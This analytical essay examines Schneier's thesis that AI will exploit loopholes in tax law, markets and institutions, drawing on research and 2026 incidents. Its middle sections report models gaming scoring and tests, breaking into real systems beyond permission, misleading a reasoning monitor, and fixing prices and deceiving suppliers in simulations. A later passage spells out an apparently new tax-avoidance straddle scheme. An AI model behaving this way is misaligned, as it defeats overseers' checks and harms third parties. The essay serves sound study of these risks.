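# Schneier's thesis that AI systems will hack laws, markets and institutions

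## Schneier's argument that AI will find loopholes in any system of rules

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School and has written a newsletter on computer security since 1998. In April 2021 Harvard's Belfer Center published his essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), which argues that AI systems will find and use loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and political procedures faster than institutions can close them. He developed the idea in a book, *A Hacker's Mind*, which Norton published in February 2023, and returned to it in an August 2026 keynote at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. The keynote was published in print that November as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026).

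The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described a similar danger three years before the essay. In *Human Indignity* (2018) he imagined a superintelligent AI running a corporation, acting as its own lawyer and discovering "zero-day law exploits". (In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the people responsible for a system don't yet know about.) He too named the US tax code as a target, and he predicted that every type of cyberattack would have a legal counterpart. Yampolskiy's scenario requires a superintelligence and a legal way for an AI to run a company, while Schneier's requires neither and is therefore harder to treat as a problem for later.

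### What Schneier means by a hack

Schneier applies the term "hacking" to any system of rules, not just computers. A hack, in his sense, follows the rules but subverts their intent at someone else's expense. Hiding income from the tax office is cheating rather than hacking, because it breaks the rules. Claiming a deduction as the legislature intended isn't hacking either.

The essay also has a second, looser definition, which covers anything a system allows that its designers neither intended nor foresaw, whether or not it harms anyone else. Schneier has tended to use this definition since, in *New Book*, the November 2022 post announcing *A Hacker's Mind*, and in the keynote.

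Schneier's usual example is the tax code. Like software, it takes inputs (a year's financial information) and produces an output (the tax owed), and the same inputs are supposed to give the same output every time. Also like software, it is full of mistakes. Legislators misword clauses, forget cases, or pass provisions that interact in ways nobody thought through. The statutes come to about 2,600 pages by Schneier's count, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000.

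Most such mistakes help nobody. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in a hurry in December 2017, put military families' death benefits in the wrong category of income, and by Schneier's account surviving relatives got surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this kind of mistake a bug. He calls a bug a loophole, or vulnerability, only if somebody can use it to their advantage, and no taxpayer can use this one to pay less.

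The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a loophole in this sense, and Schneier names Google and Apple among the companies that profited. Ireland taxed companies managed in Ireland, while the United States went by where a company was registered, so a firm registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda could be resident for tax in neither country. A technology company would assign its intellectual property to such a firm. A second Irish subsidiary, which made the sales, then paid the firm royalties for using that property, routing the money through a Dutch company to avoid withholding tax. The loophole was the mismatch between the countries' laws, and the chain of subsidiaries was the exploit, meaning the steps by which someone profits from a loophole. Schneier calls the result unintended and unanticipated in all three countries. He cites an estimate that US companies avoid nearly $200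 billion in tax a year, though that figure covers all corporate tax avoidance.

His example of a patch, a change that closes a loophole, comes from the same 2017 act. The act capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, and some homeowners realized they could pay their 2018 bill in the last days of 2017 and deduct it under the old rules. On 27 December, five days after the act became law, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that the deduction applied only to taxes that local authorities had already assessed in 2017, which ruled out most of the prepayments. This patch was easy because the IRS only had to state how it read the law, and Congress didn't have to act. Schneier treats this as the lucky case. Officials can't close every loophole with a ruling, it is often unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should act, and a repair that needs a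 new statute can take years.

### The argument and its premises

Schneier doesn't number his steps, but the case comes apart into five fairly cleanly:

1. Every system of rules contains loopholes.
2. Until now, finding a new one has taken human expertise and time, both of which are scarce.
3. AI removes that limit.
4. Institutions patch their rules at a pace that suits human hackers.
5. So AI systems will turn up loopholes faster than institutions can repair them.

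Schneier's argument depends heavily on his claim that few people exploit loopholes, which explains how the tax system can still raise money if loopholes are everywhere. He says that few people have the skill to look for them, that those who do have limited time, and that concern for their reputation or fear of punishment holds them back. Even a corporation, which he likens (after the legal scholar Joel Bakan) to an immortal sociopath, leaves its decisions to people. An AI system, in his account, has none of these limits. In a summary for the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, he predicted that an AI system that found hundreds of tax loopholes would "overwhelm the underlying systems".

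Skilled people may already find plenty of loopholes, most of which tax authorities and courts refuse to honour. If so, the difficulty of finding loopholes was never the main limit on exploiting them, and using AI to find them more easily would change less than Schneier thinks. His conclusion also depends on loopholes still being fixed slowly as AI finds them faster, but he expects that lawmakers could use the same tools to check their own draft bills.

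In 2021 Schneier argued that AI would exceed even a large team of accountants in speed, scale and scope, and the 2022 announcement added sophistication to the list. A search for loopholes that takes people months might take a machine hours, so a legislature could return from recess to find a year's worth of new schemes in use. His precursor is high-frequency trading, where ordinary programs carry out strategies designed by people faster than any person can react.

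Scale concerns what happens after somebody finds a loophole, since software can then use it for a million clients as easily as for one. Schneier's example is DoNotPay, an automated service that has helped drivers overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. The example is odd because a city that lets drivers contest tickets presumably intends them to do so, which means this isn't a hack by his own definition. It does show how many cases a procedure can suddenly have to handle.

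Scope, in his usage, is the range of systems within reach. Institutions have been handing decisions on bail, loans and job applications to software, and each handover gives an exploit another place to do damage. Sophistication refers to strategies too intricate for a person to think of, or perhaps even to recognise afterwards. Schneier's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that, he says, no human would have chosen. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Prepare for AI Hackers*, that AI hackers are "a different animal", not merely faster or more numerous. Of the four, sophistication affects repair most directly, because a tax authority can't close a loophole it hasn't noticed.

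Schneier distinguishes two ways AI systems could come to exploit loopholes. In instructed hacking, a person gives an AI system the world's tax codes and asks it for profitable loopholes. In unprompted hacking, an AI system exploits a loophole while pursuing an ordinary goal, though nobody asked it to. He compares this to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded. He thinks unprompted hacking is worse because we might never know it had happened.

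Schneier's example involves human engineers at Volkswagen, who programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and run the pollution controls only during it. In normal driving the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and by Schneier's count the company got away with it for over ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University tested some of the cars on the road. Because Volkswagen broke the law, this was strictly speaking cheating, not a hack. The engineers knew what they were doing, and any of them could have revealed it. An AI system asked for engine software that maximises performance and passes the test might find the same trick. Its programmers would be pleased with the results and would not know about the trick, so they could not reveal it.

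This argument is about detection and doesn't establish that unprompted hacking would do more harm. People who ask an AI to find a loophole also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### What he expected in 2021, and what the keynote changes

Schneier was more cautious in the 2021 essay than its title suggests. He wrote that before an AI system can start looking for hacks, someone has to put the rules into a form a computer can process, set a goal, and supply feedback on progress. The game of Go meets these conditions perfectly, but most human institutions don't, because their rules are ambiguous and much of what matters lies outside the rules.

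Schneier expected AI to find hacks in finance first, because financial rules lend themselves to calculation. He thought a system given market data, regulations and news, and told to make the maximum profit legally, would find novel hacks, and he guessed that this "isn't very far off". He thought AI could also find hacks in parts of tax law, but that the ambiguous parts would keep tax lawyers fully employed for the foreseeable future. Even so, he expected to learn within a decade whether AI could find dozens, hundreds or thousands of unknown tax loopholes.

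Schneier thought AI would take much longer to find loopholes in sports and legislatures. Hockey players once found that curving the blades of their sticks, which the rules didn't cover, made shots faster and the game more dangerous. An AI would have to understand bodies and aerodynamics as well as the rules to invent that. To find new ways of gaming a legislature, it would have to model how people behave in groups, which he thought would take a long time. He called a world full of AI hackers "still a science-fiction problem", but not a stupid one.

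Early in the essay, Schneier argues that systems that run on flexible norms are more open to hacking because they leave more room for interpretation, but he later argues that ambiguity protects them. Both can be true if vague rules contain more loopholes but a machine that needs formal rules can't find them. The protection then lasts only as long as machines need formal rules. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, read statutes in ordinary language. Schneier discussed an early LLM, GPT-3, in 2021, but he considered its ability to write essays and propaganda, not to read law.

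By August 2026, Schneier had dropped much of his caution. He told DEF CON that the trends he describes are "starting to happen now" and require no major breakthrough. AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer code, largely on their own. He also said that hacks nobody asked for would now come from bad prompting, so anyone who types a careless request can set one off. The older cases came from goals or rewards that engineers had specified badly.

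The progress Schneier points to is in code, and he extends it to tax and finance with the same analogy he drew in 2021. He is more guarded about law in particular. When a German project reported using LLMs to find flaws in that country's legal system, he wrote in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), "Still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming."

### Gödel and the claim that every rule system has loopholes

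In 2021, Schneier used a mathematical result to support his premise that loopholes are everywhere. He wrote that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that all mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and Schneier believes that this holds more generally. Reviewers repeated the point, and Ben Rothke's *Book Review* for the RSA Conference, a security industry event, presents Gödel's theorems as the reason nobody can create an unbreakable system.

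Gödel's theorems don't show that every system of rules is incomplete or inconsistent. They show that a consistent formal system contains a statement it can neither prove nor disprove, provided that a machine could list its axioms and that it can express the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers. Not all mathematical systems meet these conditions. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is both consistent and complete. A tax code isn't a formal system of this sort either, and judges settle the cases that its text doesn't.

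A more serious problem is that incompleteness and loopholes are different defects. An incomplete system has no answer to some question, whereas a loophole typically appears where the rules give a clear answer that the people who wrote them dislike. The Double Irish worked because Irish and American law each clearly determined where a company was resident. A code with no gaps or contradictions could still be full of loopholes, because a loophole is a mismatch between the rules and a purpose that lies outside them.

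Schneier's argument doesn't need Gödel. In the matching passage of the keynote, he says only that even the best-designed rules will be incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous, and that there will be hacks as long as people want to subvert a system's goals. He supports this better elsewhere by observing that nobody who states a goal can list every exception, and that complicated rules interact in ways their drafters didn't foresee. These generalisations about drafters' limited foresight are hard to dispute.

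Schneier's thesis requires more than the existence of loopholes in every system of rules. Every tax code could have some loophole, but few that are both worth much money and likely to stay open for more than a week. Officials would fall behind in closing loopholes only if many valuable ones were still undiscovered. Whether there are that many can't be deduced from a general principle, so someone has to examine the rules themselves.

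### Is everything a hack?

The other weak point is Schneier's broad definition of "hacking". Reviewers mostly liked *A Hacker's Mind*, and their complaints about this are mild. *How to Know if You're a Hacker, and Other Life Hacks* says "the massive scope of hacking as he defines it" sometimes leads to "bland generality" in the prose. The book's examples range widely. Florentine cooks got around a limit of one roast per banquet by serving roasts inside other roasts. Voltaire and his friends bought every ticket in a lottery whose payout exceeded the tickets' total price.

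The way sympathetic reviewers use the word "hack" is more telling, because it suggests that Schneier's definition excludes little. Cory Doctorow, reviewing the book on Pluralistic, described it as framing everything from street protests to tax-cheating as hacks, although Schneier says that hacking is not cheating. The Associated Press review *Digital Tech Advances, AI Spur Hacking of Society* gives as "a simple hack" the example of posting an envelope without stamps so that the mail would carry it home for free. The netwars review *A Hacker's Mind* describes Donald Trump as having hacked the US government by breaking its norms. That case is harder to judge, because formal rules may well allow what a norm forbids, and Schneier counts norms as part of the system.

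Such a broad definition of "hack" does little harm in a book about power and security, but it matters more in a forecast. If the word covers any clever or self-interested use of rules, the prediction that AI systems will hack society cannot fail, because somebody will always be using one to get a better deal. Schneier himself recently complained about loose use of the term. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he wrote that press coverage of AI now calls "pretty much anything off-script" hacking.

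Schneier concedes that his definition of a hack is subjective. He wrote this in 2021 and repeated it in the keynote, adding that the word implies novelty and cleverness. A reader of his blog objected that a loophole that survives an audit or a trial is a legitimate part of the rules, and proves only that the accountant understood them better than the people who wrote them. Schneier answered, "Yes. Exactly," and added that hackers understand code better than its developers do. So he doesn't use the word to accuse anyone of breaking the law, and he counts slam dunks and certificates of deposit as hacks that became accepted parts of their systems.

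That answers the objection about legitimacy, but not the question Rothke raised in passing about who defines intent when a system has many designers or has changed over time. The question applies even to Schneier's best example, the Double Irish. Ireland drew jobs and investment from the companies that used it, and kept the residence rule for years while they did so, so it isn't obvious that its lawmakers didn't want the result. The stricter of Schneier's 2021 definitions is better for testing a forecast, since it at least requires that someone loses. Unlike a parking appeal, however many a machine can file, a new scheme is a hack on anyone's reading if it fits the words of a statute, defeats a purpose its drafters put on record and leaves other taxpayers with the bill.

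## Whether AI systems exploit rules without being told to

In 2021 Schneier summed up his thesis as a generalisation of specification gaming, a problem AI researchers already knew well. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, happens when an AI system meets its stated goal in a way its designers didn't want. Most known cases came from games and simulations. Schneier expects AI systems to exploit tax law, markets and politics in the same way.

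### How a system learns to game its goal

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. The system tries an action, a program gives the result a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely in future. Training uses only the reward, not what the action is really worth to the designer, so it reinforces a ruinous solution as strongly as a neat one with the same score. Designers choose a reward that matches the real value of every action they can think of. A wide enough search will reach actions they didn't think of, and some of those have a high reward but little value to the designer.

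In one of Schneier's examples, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack blocks, and they measured height by the position of one block's bottom face. The system learned to flip that block upside down, which raises the bottom face without any stacking. In another example, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. The vacuum cleaner was a real machine, so the problem isn't limited to simulations.

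Neither system needed to understand that it was evading a rule. Each found a high-scoring action by chance and then repeated it. But this requires a system to make a great many attempts, using few resources for each, and to receive a score after every one.

### From blocks to laws

Schneier uses ordinary language to extend the point from blocks to society. If you ask someone for coffee, they pour you a cup or walk to the corner shop. You don't have to tell them not to buy a coffee plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger. People fill the gaps in a request with common sense and goodwill, and Schneier argues that an AI system can't be relied on to do so. He compares it to a genie that can grant a wish in a way you don't want, however carefully you word it, because every wording leaves something out.

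The point about wishes is sound, and it also applies to statutes. The Volkswagen case fits the pattern closely. An emissions test is a fixed laboratory procedure that produces a number, and regulators used that number as a stand-in for pollution on the road. A system that learned by maximising its test results would have tended to learn to detect the test, for the same reason that the vacuum cleaner went into reverse. Schneier adds that programmers who know the Volkswagen story can forbid that trick, but not tricks they haven't anticipated.

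Few legal rules resemble a training reward as closely as an emissions test does. A program can compute a reward millions of times, in a fraction of a second each, and a failed attempt has no real consequences. A company that tries a doubtful tax scheme files one return a year and may wait years for an audit. If it loses, it owes the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. Nobody could train an AI system by letting it make millions of mistakes on a real tax authority. The people who enforce the law can also react to a scheme that no rule mentions. Even in the Volkswagen case, US law already banned software that turned off pollution controls outside the test.

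Developers could get around this by building a simulated tax authority with automatic scoring, but a system trained on it might learn only the simulation's flaws. Alternatively, a system could pick up a habit of gaming scores during training and carry it into work that nobody scores. Schneier's argument depends on this second possibility. It is a realistic one for large language models, because developers train them partly on automatically scored tasks, such as programming, and people then ask them in ordinary language to do many other jobs.

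### Do AI systems know when they are cheating?

Schneier's 2021 claim that an AI system "doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating" describes current language models poorly, though it was a fair description of the vacuum cleaner.

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had interfered with the scoring or timing of several programming tasks instead of doing them as instructed. When the researchers asked o3 whether this fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. Later that year a test called ImpossibleBench gave models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of one set of these tasks.

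In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in the training of its Claude models. It counted training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Late in training, these made up between 2% and 3% of episodes for each of five models. In about 42% of the cases from Claude Mythos 5, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check the constraint. In another 13% it found a loophole, such as deciding that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. These loophole cases are close to what Schneier means by a hack, although the rules belonged to a programming exercise rather than a statute.

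Schneier softened his claim a little in the 2026 keynote, saying that AI doesn't understand context, "at least not in the same way" as people do. But he and Barath Raghavan, his co-author on several essays about this, still write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills". The evidence suggests that models often do grasp this context, but that grasping it doesn't determine whether they act on it. The genie is a better comparison than the machine with no idea of cheating, because a genie who twists a wish has usually understood it.

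Schneier now calls all this "genie behavior". In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan propose a standard way to measure it, by scoring AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) on how far they depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that researchers have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. An agent might misread the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when the user wanted coffee. Or it might deliver exactly what the user wanted but do damage by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. The airline case is the one that matters for Schneier's thesis, because the user may be happy with the result.

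### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. In the four incidents that Anthropic's assessment covers, the company had asked a Claude model to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic didn't specify which systems were off limits.

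Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when that could do harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more often that it might be doing real harm, but it acted much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

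Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right this time when they concluded that their surroundings were simulated.

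Other testers have seen the same thing. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one security challenge 122 times and found that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

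The incidents are weaker evidence for Schneier's thesis than they appear. The models had already been instructed to attack something and chose only the target themselves. Breaking into a company's computers is also a crime rather than a clever use of the rules. The incidents do show that some models will break an unstated limit when it keeps them from reaching the goal.

Anthropic also has better evidence on whether the habit carries over to other tasks. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to game its rewards, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This suggests that gaming scores in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, at least when a model is deliberately trained to do it. The problem also occurs outside security exercises. In simulated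 software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, although Mythos 5.1 never did.

Schneier also worried that we might never find out about an unprompted hack. Language models may make such hacks easier to detect, because they usually write out their reasoning before they act, whereas Volkswagen's software kept no record of its reasons. But the written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic left out the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

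Schneier thinks the press has exaggerated some of these stories, such as reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. The agent did probe the site for weaknesses and bypass its controls on automated visitors, but Schneier pointed out in September 2026 that the file it was looking for was already public. He added that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting on its own. That is hard to reconcile with the keynote, in which he called unprompted hacking the worse of the two dangers.

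### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software is a clearer legal example. Competition law mostly forbids agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the European Union's equivalent covers agreements and "concerted practices". Two petrol stations that watch each other's prices and separately decide not to start a price war generally break neither law. If pricing programs reach high prices in the same way, they comply with the letter of the law but defeat its purpose at customers' expense, which is a hack even by Schneier's stricter definition.

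Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to do this. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a program that chose among 15 prices in every round. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often over time. After each round, it updated the table using the profit it had just made.

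The economists measured the outcome as Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is the average profit the programs earned, πN is the profit under ordinary competition, and πM is the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The programs typically had a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main version of the experiment, Δ was about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

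High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Without being told to, each program had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

The pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. At one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years, so a shop couldn't train its program this way on real customers. It would have to train the program in a simulation first and hope that its competitors' programs behaved like the simulated ones.

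In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had instances of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and innocent-looking changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how far above. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

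Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives AI models a simulated vending machine business to run for a year and scores them on their final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), in a July run where drinks cost $1.50 wholesale, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

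The most detailed results concern Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

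These models made explicit agreements by email, which competition law already forbids, so they had not found a loophole. A regulator who obtained the emails would have a straightforward case. But the models' behavior shows that a model can settle on price-fixing when its goal is simply to make money. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI managers of simulated businesses that were losing money often chose harmful ways to win it back.

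But a profit goal doesn't always lead to collusion. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of those three newer models colluded, though all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games without a cartel, whereas Fable 5 had proposed several cartels in its own contest and still come last.

All these simulated markets leave out much of what makes collusion difficult. Real sellers have different costs and products, high prices attract new competitors, and large customers can bargain or go elsewhere. The simulations also have no competition authority, no fines, and no leniency for the first cartel member to confess. The vending machine models had also identified their customers as simulated. There is some evidence from a real market, however. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and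 colleagues found that where two stations made up a local market, profit margins rose if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how they set prices.

### The prompter or the training?

In September 2026, Schneier wrote that he dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it "deflects the responsibility from the prompters", who are often the AI companies. He also blamed the prompters in his remark about bad prompting in the keynote.

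His essays with Raghavan, by contrast, fault the AI system rather than the user's instructions. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan say of the Hugging Face break-in that "the instructions were fine". Their essay on the genie coefficient proposes holding users responsible only for the plain intent of a request. If the system violates the request's reasonable meaning, they write, "that's the AI's misbehavior, not the user's".

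The two positions agree when the company giving the instructions also trained the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic had, but they conflict when an ordinary customer writes the request. In that case, the genie argument is a reason not to blame the customer, because it makes little sense to fault someone for leaving a loophole if no wording can close them all.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 supports placing much of the responsibility on training. The company trained two versions. One practised on tasks it couldn't legitimately complete and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.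 In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks showed less biased reasoning, with a median score of 2 compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst.

Training doesn't explain everything. Anthropic found no single root cause. If the rewards were directly teaching biased reasoning, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it didn't. Users also decide how much access to give a system. One reader of the genie coefficient essay argued that anyone who relies on a tool they know to be unreliable should be responsible for the result, like a company that builds a bridge from substandard steel.

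An AI system can exploit a rule without giving its user a reason to complain. If a shopkeeper asks software for higher profits and it learns not to compete, the shopkeeper has nothing to regret and the developer has a satisfied customer. The people paying the higher prices never gave the software any instructions. Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that somebody will complain, like the person who regrets a wish in the genie stories or a company whose AI agent deletes its database.

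## Whether AI can find real loopholes in law

Language models have largely removed one of the obstacles Schneier saw in 2021, because they can read a statute without anyone first translating it into a formal language. He also expected AI to become good at finding flaws in software, and it largely has. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, assumes that AI agents can break into computer systems and calls the search for flaws in law a "more pernicious type of hacking".

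AI's success at finding flaws in software may not carry over to law. A hacker who suspects a flaw in a program can run the attack and soon see whether it works. A clever reading of a statute works only if officials, and in the end judges, accept it. If an AI system produces a hundred such readings, someone still has to find out which ones they would accept.

### Flaws hidden in statutes

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, built a test of whether language models can find serious flaws in legislation. A legal zero-day, in their definition, is a discovery about how the law works that meets five conditions:

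1. It is new.
2. It takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

The main example comes from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members turned out to hold a second citizenship under another country's laws, in some cases without knowing it. During the crisis, which lasted about 18 months, the deputy prime minister lost his seat and the government risked losing its majority. Even this case doesn't fully fit the second condition, because the High Court had to decide who was disqualified.

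A legal zero-day differs from a hack in Schneier's sense because it has to cause disruption but nobody has to profit from it. Most tax schemes would not count as legal zero-days, since they disrupt nothing and pay off only if they survive a challenge.

For the test, lawyers wrote nine puzzles based on legislation from Australia, the UK, India and Brazil. Each lawyer took a statute in their own field, found a clause on which much of the rest depended, and altered it so that it still looked sensible but no longer served its purpose. Each puzzle took three to ten hours. In one, the lawyer narrowed some technical definitions. They still matched the ordinary meaning of the terms, but the prohibitions no longer covered conduct that should have been illegal.

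Each model received the original legislation and the altered act, and had to explain what was wrong and why it mattered. Another AI model graded each answer by comparing it with the lawyer's. Its grades matched the lawyers' grades on all 25 answers that lawyers had also graded.

The best of the six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 10% of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 6.7%, and the lowest score was 1.85%. Diakopoulos reports that four of the nine puzzles were never solved by any model, and that success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. The ranking means little with so few puzzles, since Gemini's 10% has a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

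The test was easier than real life in that the lawyers had cut the statutes down to the relevant sections, which removed most of the searching. It was harder in that each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that found some other real flaw got no credit. The models also had no internet access, because a search might have revealed the answer. Diakopoulos assumes they would do much better with it. That may be true where legal commentary helps, but there is no commentary on undiscovered flaws.

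The age of the models matters more, because all six date from the first half of 2025. The version of the study published in *AI and Ethics* in 2026 still gives 10% as the highest score. These results are a starting point for comparison but provide little evidence of what current models can do.

### Known tax schemes, and one that seems to be new

In December 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, a law professor and two computer scientists, proposed Shelter Check, a system that would search tax law for avoidance schemes so that the government could act first. Their 2025 paper, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models had the necessary skills. For it they assembled 36 known American schemes, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The public sources leave out the details that would let someone copy a scheme, so an expert needed at least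 nine hours to reconstruct each one.

One test measured whether models could recognise a scheme that doesn't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it would certainly fail, then asked the models whether it was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could plausibly defend it. OpenAI's o3 wrongly called 12 of the altered schemes viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 14 viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. Claude had also called 35 of the 36 original schemes viable, so its approval was weak evidence that a scheme was viable.

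In another test, the models had to supply one missing step of a scheme. The best model gave an answer equivalent to the original step slightly more than half the time.

The hardest task was to devise a whole scheme. The researchers gave two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant legal texts, some background facts and a goal such as creating an artificial loss. A tax expert graded the schemes from 0 to 3. A scheme earned a 3 if it worked under those texts and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. o1-preview earned the top grade for 11 of its 36 schemes and Claude for 7.

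One of o1-preview's 11 appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments designed so that one gains whatever the other loses. A taxpayer buys the largest share of a common trust fund, a pooled fund that passes its gains and losses on to its investors, and the fund enters into a straddle. Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% and each side of the straddle moves by $100:

1. The fund sells the losing side, and $80 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
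2. The other investors put in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to, say, 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning side, and only $20 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer reports a net loss of $60 on a bet that broke even. Congress's rule against straddle schemes postpones the loss if the winning side is still unsold at the end of the year, but selling both sides within the year avoids the rule. The other investors take on most of the taxable gain, so the scheme presumably needs partners who pay little tax.

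Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier trace of the scheme. But the model had a lot of help, because its prompt came from a known scheme that already used common trust funds and straddles, and it recombined those parts. In real tax planning, much of the work is finding the few provisions, among hundreds of thousands of pages, that belong together. The top grade is also only an expert's opinion, and the IRS or a court could disagree. If the scheme works, it is a loophole by Schneier's stricter definition, because other taxpayers would bear the cost.

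Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones would probably devise better schemes. But o1-preview produced 25 schemes that fell short of the top grade, and someone had to separate them from the 11 that earned it. When the researchers asked newer models to grade the schemes, the models' marks agreed poorly with the expert's. The rank correlation was 0.48 for o3 and for Gemini and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Claude marked half the schemes higher than the expert had. Many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, so finding loopholes with AI is still expensive if a lawyer has to check every idea.

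### Turning law into logic

A program that could work out the legal consequences of a scheme for itself would need less of the expert's time. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind. The prototype represents a small selection of tax and company law as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. One rule grants a deduction to a holding company based in Ireland but managed from elsewhere. A user can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Prolog.

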